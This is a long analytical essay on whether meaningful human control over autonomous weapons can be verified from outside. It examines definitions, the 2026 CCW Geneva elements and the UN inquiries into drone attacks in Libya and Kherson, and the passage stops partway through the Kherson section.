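# Can meaningful human control over autonomous weapons be checked without inspecting the weapon?

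## Why human control over a weapon is hard to see

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. A remotely operated weapon also has no crew on board, but a person at a distance chooses its targets and commands each attack. The Reaper, a remotely operated drone that British forces flew over Afghanistan, released a missile or bomb only on a command from its flight crew.

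Since 2014, governments have discussed whether international rules should require people to keep control over the use of force as weapons become more autonomous. Such rules are unusually hard to check because they govern how a person and a machine interact, which inspectors can't count the way they count missiles. The same drone can attack under remote control one day and on its own the next, depending on its software.

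### The person and the loop

Military writers often describe a person's role in an attack by its position relative to a "loop". Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, traces the word to the American colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. With a person "in" the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a person "on" the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the person "out of" the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human intervention after it is activated.

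The US Department of Defense uses these categories in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is. A "fire and forget" missile guides itself after launch, but it still has a person in the loop because a person chose the target.

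States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) describe weapons "capable of selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention". The American definition also depends on what a weapon can do once someone activates it. A drone that can select and attack targets on its own meets both definitions, even if its owner has never used that ability.

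### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. The paper dealt with an ambiguity in British policy. The government had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" from there, and could be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

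Article 36 replied that requiring only "human control" excludes almost nothing, since a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It asked instead for meaningful control over each individual attack and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why any object in it has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's effects there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

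Article 36 (2016) later added to the list. Users must be able to predict, rely on and understand the technology. A person must exercise judgement while the information is still current, and someone may need the power to stop a weapon that operates for a long time. The organisation said that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. It also argued that, in equally complex surroundings, control shrinks as a weapon operates independently over a larger area and for longer, because people enter and leave the area and the commander's intentions may change after launch.

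Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed a rival definition in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They feared that without a clear definition the phrase would become a platitude. Their version has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control. They argued that any usable definition has to fit weapons that armed forces already use, such as a missile that a fighter pilot fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. In their view the pilot has meaningful control even though she may have only seconds to act, everything she knows comes from sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile after she fires.

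Kakko describes a similar-looking case in which the person lacks meaningful control. A person sits in a box with a screen. The system suggests an action, and the person presses yes or no. With no reason to doubt the machine, the person goes along with the suggestion, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The pilot and the person in the box both press a button in response to a machine's output. They differ in training, knowledge of the situation and readiness to refuse, but none of these differences changes how the missile flies.

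People who use the phrase also disagree about its purpose. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that treats meaningful human control as a means of complying with existing international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. Another school treats it as a separate requirement, so an autonomous weapon could be illegal even if it met all of those duties. The choice affects what an outsider needs to find out. A long run of strikes that met those duties is at least some evidence of compliance on the first view, but it proves very little on the second, because the lack of human control is itself the violation.

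Governments have proposed other wordings. Israel has spoken of "appropriate human involvement" and the United States of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service points out that the US wording does not require manual control of the weapon. The 2026 Geneva text has "human judgement and control". The choice of adjective may matter less than what people are meant to control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, asked whether people should control weapon systems, the critical functions of those systems, or individual attacks, and warned that speakers often left this open. Most of the definitions still include information, time to judge, power to intervene, and a person who is accountable.

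### The talks in Geneva and New York

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a few states can hold up a result. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has met under the treaty since 2017, and its mandate runs to the end of 2026. Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that a binding duty to keep meaningful human control is hard to agree there because it needs new diplomatic language and because states are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy.

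The UN General Assembly in New York has also taken up the subject, adopting resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and holding informal consultations in May 2025. Delegates have discussed issues the Geneva group does not address, such as human rights law and the spread of these weapons. Blanchard and Goussac describe the New York meetings as deliberately modest and say they complement the Geneva group's work but have not replaced it so far.

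A growing number of states favour a two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons and uses of them that are unlawful in all circumstances, and restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons. An outsider has to know what a weapon can do to check a ban on its type, and what someone did with it on a particular day to check a limit on its use.

### One drone with three settings

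Imagine a small attack drone with a camera, a radio link, an onboard processor and an explosive charge. Its software has three settings.

- **Steering.** A person watches the video and flies the drone to impact.
- **Tracking.** A person picks a target on the screen, and the software follows that target to impact, even if the radio link fails. This is a form of terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last stretch.
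- **Search.** A person sends the drone to an area. The software looks for objects that match a stored description, picks one and attacks it.

The drone has the same airframe, motor, camera, processor and charge in all three settings. In steering and tracking, a person is still in the loop because a person has chosen the target. The "small technical step" in the British doctrine note is the move to search. But if a definition is based on capability, this drone is an autonomous weapon whichever setting its operator selects, because search is always available.

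The case for pessimism about checking then runs as follows.

1. The difference between the settings lies in the software.
2. Nobody can see software from outside the weapon.
3. Therefore the drone's conduct cannot show whether a person or the software picked the target.

The first premise is true of this drone because the example stipulates it. On a real drone, the search setting might need a better processor or camera than steering does, and someone with the wreckage could then look for that part. The second premise has good support. In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) observes that AI algorithms run "invisibly", with no obvious outward markers, which makes it hard to determine whether a person or an AI controls a given function. He reports that many experts have concluded that inspectors would need access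 to all of a weapon's software, since any part left unread could hide a program that controls the use of force. Armed forces guard that software closely and are unlikely to let inspectors read it.

Software that nobody can see may still leave observable traces, so the conclusion does not follow from the premises. In the steering setting, the drone needs a working radio link until impact, and someone with the right receiver might detect it. A drone that loses its link and still turns to follow a moving lorry is not under remote control at that moment. Operators can testify, and the attacking state may hold records of what its people and machines did. Whether conduct can show who chose the target is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may depend on which two settings are being compared.

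Telling steering from tracking and search looks feasible in principle. Tracking and search are harder to tell apart, because in both the drone may fly its last stretch in radio silence and follow its target with the same precision. They differ in whether a person picked that lorry beforehand, which the drone's behaviour in the last stretch may not reveal. An owner with something to hide can also create misleading evidence, for instance by transmitting a signal that the drone does not need.

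### Three questions that need different evidence

Debates about checking often run together three questions that the drone helps to keep apart.

*Capability* is whether the weapon can attack on its own. The example drone always has this capability. *Mode of use* is whether the weapon acted on its own in a given attack, which for the drone depends on its setting. *Quality of judgement* is whether the person in control understood the situation and really decided. Diplomats in Geneva have made a distinction similar to the one between capability and mode of use. They distinguish "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, from "control in use", and Article 36 (2019) took up this distinction in a statement to the expert group.

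Evidence of how a drone was used only partly shows what it can do, and vice versa. Proof that a drone attacked in the search setting also proves that it can search. But even a thousand attacks in the steering setting don't show whether it can, since search software may sit unused in memory. Finding that software on a captured drone proves that the drone has the capability, but doesn't show how its owner's other drones found their targets last week.

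Quality of judgement is even more independent of the weapon. Someone may steer a drone by hand into a house because a list named the address, without asking who lives there or how the address got onto the list. The mode of use is then human, but the judgement is poor. A person can also exercise good judgement over a weapon that fires by itself. Ships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and Article 36 reports the argument that such systems are lawful because the operator understands what the sensors react to and controls where and for how long they run. A commander who lets a drone search a small patch of empty sea for ten minutes, knowing that only enemy warships are there, may direct and limit the force better than the person in Kakko's box. To judge such cases, an outsider must know what the person knew and how much time they had, which even a complete copy of the drone's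 software would not show.

### How much certainty is enough

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps a rule, and it has never provided certainty. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) notes that the most common task in nuclear arms control is verifying the numbers of defined objects, such as missiles and bombers. He adds that even this will never be perfect, and that small, easily hidden things are the hardest to find. A software setting is extremely small and easy to hide, so it would be among the hardest.

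The usual standard for verification comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Mittelsteadt quotes him as saying that verification is effective if, when the other side breaks a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the violation can be detected in time to respond and deny that side the benefit. The United States has judged treaties by much the same test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Nitze applied this reasoning to the INF Treaty, the 1987 US-Soviet agreement that abolished a class of land-based missiles. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told senators that no verification regime could rule out hidden Soviet missiles. But a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and without flight tests the Soviet military would trust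 it less every year.

That reassurance applies poorly to the drone. Its owner has no secret force to hide, because a software update could turn thousands of permitted drones into forbidden ones by switching them to search shortly before an offensive. Test flights need not reveal the change, since the owner may fly the drones openly for permitted purposes. A state worried about facing such a fleet would need to learn of the capability beforehand, and the conduct of earlier attacks may never reveal it. Weaker checks can still have some value. Mittelsteadt adds that a chance of discovery may discourage cheating even where detection falls short of Nitze's test, and states have concluded some arms treaties with no verification.

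Nitze's test also has a military purpose that rules on human control only partly share. He could disregard a violation too small to change the balance of forces. A humanitarian rule applies to each attack, so one drone that selects a family car as its target in the search setting may break it without affecting the war. Proof that arrives two years later still matters to the victims and to a court, although it is far too late for the response Nitze had in mind.

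## The 2026 Geneva text and the facts each rule depends on

The expert group in Geneva adopted by consensus a "set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The official date is 4 September 2026, but delegates had stopped the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The elements are not legally binding and appear in the group's final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group's mandate, which Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* quotes, was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states could agree on the wording without agreeing that it would ever become law.

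The following week the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the resulting text to diplomats preparing the treaty's review conference. The UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his summary. The text describes the weapons it covers, affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them and sets out prohibitions. It requires human judgement and control and lists measures for exercising them. Further measures are meant to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand its use and expected effects. The last set of measures deals with responsibility.

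The wording kept changing until the final evening. The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version dated 18 December 2025 from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), contains several provisions that were later dropped. Paragraph numbers also changed. In the UN's automatic transcripts, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the rule on legal reviews is paragraph 39 on 2 September and paragraph 37 two days later.

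### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Some delegations wanted to narrow this to systems designed for the purpose. According to the UN transcript of 4 September, the chair read an understanding into the record a few hours before the adoption. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, that a system's primary function and design purpose make no difference, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on those criteria.

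The drone with three settings therefore falls under the text, even if its maker built it for remote control. A definition based on purpose would have been harder to check, because it would have required evidence of the designers' intentions, and any owner could have called the search a secondary feature. The chair's statement leaves open whether a drone that needs only a software update is already "capable".

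The characterisation makes an exception for attacks in which a person has picked a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A category of targets within which the system makes its own choice does not count as such a group.

Suppose an operator sees six army lorries on a road and sends a drone against that convoy, leaving the software to pick the lorry. The exception seems to apply here, but it does not seem to apply if the operator tells the same drone to attack any army lorry within ten kilometres. Both attacks end with a burning lorry, but they differ in what the operator saw and what instructions the drone received.

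Several states disliked the exception. According to another UN transcript from that week, Ireland called it a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer and farther a system operates. By the time the drone reaches the convoy, a civilian bus may have joined it. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have chosen each member of the group. The chair's understanding on the last day still used "specific group of targets".

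It is also unclear how the exception applies to a weapon with several settings. A drone that can search for targets keeps that capability even when its operator picks the target, so on a strict reading of "is capable of", its software always rules out the exception. A government might answer that the exception depends on who chose the target in a particular attack, which would make the record of that attack decisive.

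### What would show that a state kept a rule

The text characterises autonomous weapons by what they can do, but most of its rules govern how they are used. The December draft also had a provision on possession, under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and related matters from his revised draft of 3 September. According to that day's UN transcript, he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked diluting duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

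The deletion matters for checking because a prohibited weapon found in a depot could have been evidence against a state that had promised not to stockpile such weapons. Under a rule that covers only use, there is no breach until somebody launches the weapon.

Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), listed the draft's main measures of human control: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, a ban on the system changing its own mission, and a means of deactivation. None is among the late deletions that the organisation reported afterwards. No draft includes a method for establishing that a state has complied with these measures. The table sets out what would have to be true for each to be met and where the evidence would probably be found.

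| Rule | Fact that decides compliance | Where most of the evidence lies | What the attack's outcome adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can anticipate and limit the effects, as the law requires | Before the attack, users had good grounds to expect what the weapon would hit and could contain the harm | Software and test results; what the users knew of them | Repeated strikes on strange targets suggest a breach; a single one shows little |
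| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | Someone set limits for this mission and the weapon kept to them | Mission orders and the settings in the software | A strike outside the limits, if outsiders know what they were |
| No material change to mission parameters without a person | The software could not rewrite its own targets or limits | Software, and logs of changes to it | Very little |
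| Deactivation | A person could stop the weapon in time, or it would disable itself | The weapon's parts and software; tests of the mechanism | Live drones left lying after an attack suggest a failure |
| Responsible chain of command | Identifiable people assessed the legal duties and took the decision | Orders, records and testimony | Almost nothing about who decided |
| Testing | The state tested the weapon in conditions like those of its use, and users understood the results | Test reports and training records | Repeated errors suggest that the tests were poor |

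The outcome of a single attack is weak evidence of whether a weapon's users followed the rule on effects. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in 2 per cent of attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 attacks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. One burnt-out civilian lorry is then roughly what the users should have expected, and whether they were entitled to accept that risk is a separate legal question. Ten civilian lorries in 50 attacks would be far more than the tests predicted. Users who kept launching the drone either did not know its error rate or knew it and carried on, and both are hard to reconcile with the rule. But to make this argument, an outsider needs information that the attacker holds: how many attacks there were and whether the software chose the targets in all of them.

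The operational limits are difficult to check because the drafts contain no numbers. Under the December text, states were to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, but could decide how far. A commander who allows a drone six hours over a hundred square kilometres has set a limit. If the text had specified thirty minutes, observers who could see the drone and time its flight might have caught a violation. Without a specified figure, they would first have to learn what the commander ordered.

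Evidence about mission parameters is even less direct. A drone that leaves its assigned area may have changed its own parameters, but jamming, a faulty sensor or a new order from its operator could produce the same flight path. The December draft prohibited "significantly" modifying the parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, and the chair later replaced such words with "material". Applying either wording means comparing the parameters before and after any change.

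The deactivation rule is probably the easiest to check from a captured weapon. A self-destruct fuse is a physical part, and engineers can test whether a stop command works, although a working command doesn't show that anyone was watching. But the December draft joined the options with "and/or", so a drone with a self-destruct timer and no radio receiver could comply. The absence of a link to an operator would therefore not prove a violation.

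The software is nearly useless as evidence about the chain of command, so a check depends on what people know, and even a frank operator may be able to supply only part of that. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, examines the legal duty to verify a target before attacking. A person who has chosen the target in advance can complete every part of that duty before launch, but when the system chooses the target, nobody can complete it at the moment of activation. Testimony about the launch then covers only the category of target and the area, and the facts about the particular object are only in the data the sensors collected later.

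Testing produces the most documentation, but a state can easily satisfy the letter of a duty to test without learning much. On 2 September, delegates argued about what the tests should resemble. Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use, and Australia asked the chair to restore the word "realistic". Britain doubted that simulations were necessary in every case. A speaker for Utrecht University objected to the removal of "variable" before "environments", because a state might then test in a narrow range of conditions that its soldiers would rarely meet. Only someone who has read the test plan can tell whether a state has done this.

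### Control as each state defines it

The state whose conduct is in doubt holds much of the evidence in the table. Türkiye said for the record on 4 September that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. It added that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads the rule on mission parameters as allowing a system to navigate and protect itself within limits that a person has authorised.

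This was one government's interpretation, though it fits the drafts on software. The December text encouraged only a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices" on legal reviews, with allowance for national security and commercial secrecy. Britain told the meeting that the provision was particularly valuable because this exchange could build international confidence in how states conduct their reviews. But a government can describe its review procedure at length without disclosing what the review found about any weapon.

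Russia's position is another obstacle. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, but that states should themselves decide on its "specific forms and methods". There is a military argument for some latitude, since controlling a ship's defensive gun is different from controlling a long-range drone. But if every state picks its own form of control, outsiders have no common standard for judging an attack. One army may require a person to approve each target, while another may require a person to approve only the area. The same strike could break the first army's rules and follow the second's, and both sets of rules may be secret.

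### The four words that fell out

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and ethical considerations, and narrowed the applicable law from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. The organisation blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria complained more discreetly that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

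The four terms came from one much-disputed paragraph. Some delegations said that they were not agreed terms of humanitarian law and that states understood them differently. The chair acknowledged this view but kept the paragraph in his draft of 3 September, with added explanations. An excerpt from another UN transcript shows that he had already removed the word "adequate" because some found it ambiguous. France, Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" put back, on the grounds that no weapon is perfectly predictable. Australia argued that a weapon needs to be predictable enough to inform a person's judgement.

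Supporters of the paragraph thought the terms described what control requires. Mexico called them crucial to meaningful human control and accountability, and Ukraine said that any responsible user of such weapons must want them to be predictable and reliable. In response to the legal objection, Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, said that humanitarian law never lists predictability as a separate requirement, but that a commander cannot weigh expected civilian harm without some ability to foresee what the weapon will do.

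The same speaker pointed out that much of the substance of the four words was already elsewhere in the draft, which may be the best reason not to regret the loss of all four equally. The ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate is a rule about predictability, the provisions on testing and biased data deal with reliability, and the requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects covers a good part of explainability. Traceability had the least support from other paragraphs.

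"Traceable" was also the term that mattered most for checking. Britain explained that it usually refers to the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs. Britain wanted to drop the word and keep "explainability", which it considered closely related. The difference matters to an investigator because a traceable system leaves something to examine later, whereas explainability helps an operator understand a recommendation at the time.

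Utrecht University proposed instead that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that are good enough to recount and review how a weapon functioned. This would have fit naturally in the paragraph on investigations, which in the December draft required "effective internal mechanisms" for looking into possible violations. But on 3 September the chair said he had cut that paragraph to its essence so as not to interfere in states' internal matters. Even if adopted, Utrecht's sentence would have given the logs only to the attacking state's own investigators. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have proposed sealed attack records, a form of traceability meant to be useful to outsiders too.

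### The Red Cross proposal on weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation and asked for two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also proposed restricting all other autonomous weapons to targeting military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The December draft had included a related limit to "military objects", but the July draft did not.

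The ICRC gives humanitarian reasons for its proposal. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. The proposal would also change what an outsider has to prove, though the ICRC does not cite ease of checking as a reason for it.

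The proposed ban on targeting people depends on what the target was and whether a person or software chose it. Outside observers can see the first. If a video shows a drone following a man on foot across an open field and exploding beside him, there is little doubt that he was the target. Nobody needs to reconstruct the commander's reasoning, because the ban has no exception for good judgement. But an attack on a soldier on foot by a remotely operated drone, which the ban does not cover, may look the same on video. If the man was on a motorcycle, the drone's owner can also say that the software was targeting motorcycles.

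A captured weapon would be more informative under this ban than under the adopted rules, because the ban covers development and design as well as use. A stored target profile that describes people, together with software that attacks whatever matches it, would be evidence of a violation even before the weapon had hurt anyone. Examiners would have to check more than the list of things the software can recognise, because a drone could use a "person" category either to attack people or to break off an attack when it detects them.

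The restriction to military objectives by nature might help outsiders more. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. Under general humanitarian law, the bus can be a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, so an investigator who finds it destroyed must find out who was on it and what the attacker knew. Under the proposed restriction, no one may use an autonomous weapon against a bus at all. To show a violation, it would be enough to prove that the bus was the intended type of target and that the software selected it. The attacker could still claim that the software mistook the bus for an armoured vehicle, and testing that claim would require the stored target profile.

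Both additions would therefore make the case depend less on the quality of someone's judgement. An outsider would still have to establish the mode of use by other means. Human Rights Watch also favoured a ban on targeting people but told delegates on 1 September that the ban could wait for treaty negotiations.

### The votes in New York and the new mandate

Support for such negotiations is wide. In resolution 80/57, from its 2025 session, the UN General Assembly called on the parties to the CCW to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states backed the draft of that resolution, L.41. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution with the support of 163 states. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes an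 ICRC statement that describes the further resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

These majorities have no direct effect in Geneva, where decisions need consensus. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the effort fell short and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

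The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group will develop it over two years and recommend its legal form, which may be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

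None of these texts provides for verification. The December draft had no inspections, no declarations of weapons or software, and no body to receive complaints or judge compliance. The chair's summary of the adopted elements mentions no such measures, and the late changes that Human Rights Watch describes removed obligations. States review their own weapons, run their own tests and investigate their own incidents. The General Assembly's resolutions call for negotiations, and the November mandate leaves the content of the instrument to the next two years of talks, so states could still add a system of checks. For now, outsiders have to rely on the evidence an attack leaves behind. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

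## Two UN inquiries into drone attacks, in Libya and in Kherson

Two UN bodies have investigated drone attacks with little or no help from the side that carried them out. In March 2021 a panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made autonomous weapons against retreating troops. News outlets took this as possibly the first time drones had hunted people on their own, but the panel published almost no evidence that software had chosen the targets. In May 2025 a commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians in Kherson, a province in southern Ukraine, and it had good evidence that people had chosen the targets.

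### What the Libya panel wrote

In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey helped the government with air defences, drones and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital.

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) covers the retreat in two paragraphs of its 548 pages. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions, which are weapons that wait over an area before they strike. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, that dives at its target and explodes. The panel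 said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit which convoys. Turkey had also supplied the Bayraktar TB2, a larger armed drone, and the panel's first sentence could be true even if remotely controlled TB2s carried out nearly all the attacks. The second sentence describes the weapons' programming, but a drone that doesn't require a data link may still have one, and its operator may be using it. Even without a link, a person may have picked the target beforehand, as in the tracking setting of the example drone. The word "find" suggests that the panel was thinking of drones that search for targets, but it described no attack in which a Kargu-2 did so. In the next paragraph, the panel wrote that armed drones and autonomous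 weapons continually harassed the retreating units, again without saying how the autonomous weapons picked their targets.

The panel also did not say explicitly that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, a point Connecticut Public (2021) noted. Neither paragraph gives a place, time or victim for any strike by a Kargu-2. The panel did write of "significant casualties", but the phrase refers to the Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems of Haftar's forces. Some readers connected it with the drones' human targets. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints an article from The Verge in which James Vincent read the phrase as referring to the forces themselves.

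The date is also less certain than the press coverage suggested. Journalists placed the attack in March 2020, but the panel mentioned March only as the start of the offensive. It listed 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2 delivery, though the drones may have arrived earlier.

### The evidence behind the sentence

The panel's account of how the war turned has one general footnote for its sources, which lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The panel did not say which of these supported the claim about programming. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reported that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote follows the sentence after the claim, which is about the jamming of Haftar's drones.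 For the Kargu-2 itself, the panel referred readers to an annex with a one-page infographic.

The panel documented another case far more thoroughly. To show that a cargo ship called the Bana had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli, it published the ship's track, including the gaps where the crew had switched off the transponder, and a receipt for fuel taken on in Tripoli. It also had written testimony from three crew members and photographs of a howitzer on board. The difference probably reflects the panel's task, which was to find embargo violations. Delivering a Kargu-2 to Libya violated the embargo whether a person or the software picked its targets.

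The panel had poor access to both sides. It found that Turkey had not given it detailed answers about arms deliveries. Haftar's liaison officer, who might have put the panel in touch with soldiers who survived the attacks, joined one videoconference but never answered its letters. The panel reported making only one trip to Libya because of the pandemic, in late November 2020. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published on the French site Theatrum Belli, questioned how anyone could call the drones fully autonomous without sensors to intercept their radio communications. Such sensors would have helped, but detecting no radio signal would still not have shown whether a person had chosen the target before transmissions stopped.

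### The Turkish denials and the experts' readings

Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drones had chosen their own targets, though their accounts differ. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) cites anonymous military sources who said that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times. They said the drones flew to the target area autonomously and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive also denied autonomous attacks and, according to the EurAsian Times, stressed the role of an operator who presses a button. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that even navigation to the target was under human control, but he acknowledged that Turkey could field the autonomous capability.

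Demir and the anonymous sources may only have meant different things by "control", since a drone that flies itself along a route set by a person could fit both accounts. But Demir was describing the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, and the panel did not say whether Turkish or Libyan personnel had launched the Kargu-2s. None of the three supported his denial with flight logs, recordings or a named operator, so the denials are no better documented than the allegation.

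STM's advertising is also questionable evidence. The company says the Kargu-2's machine-learning software can respond to stationary or moving targets, including people. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary on the case, warned that such marketing is often about as credible as the denials of a state with something to hide. If the drone only locked on to targets and followed them, it resembled existing heat-seeking missiles. If it could carry out every step of an attack and distinguish many kinds of target, most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover it. The commentary guessed that the drones were somewhere in between.

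Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, was one of the first to draw attention to the passage. He told Vincent that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He thought it reasonable to say that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but doubted that anyone knew whether it had been. He also pointed out that the fighting had involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

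The two disagreed less than this suggests, because Kallenborn also separated capability from use. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he said "we don't know" whether anyone had sent the drone to attack people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can". The published evidence doesn't show whether the drone was used that way, and the claim that it can be relies largely on the word of the people who make and sell it.

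### What the commission found in Kherson

*They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people, including victims, witnesses, medical staff and local officials. Investigators also examined more than 300 publicly available videos of attacks, established where 124 of these took place, and read over 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram. They traced and interviewed victims who appeared in the videos, and collected death certificates and medical reports.

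The attacks intensified in July 2024. Russian operators on the left bank of the Dnipro sent drones across the river to Kherson city and 16 other localities along more than 100 kilometres of the Ukrainian-held bank. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. Most of the drones were consumer models that the Russians had modified to drop explosives and fly back. Many of these were made by the Chinese company DJI. The operators occasionally used drones that explode on impact.

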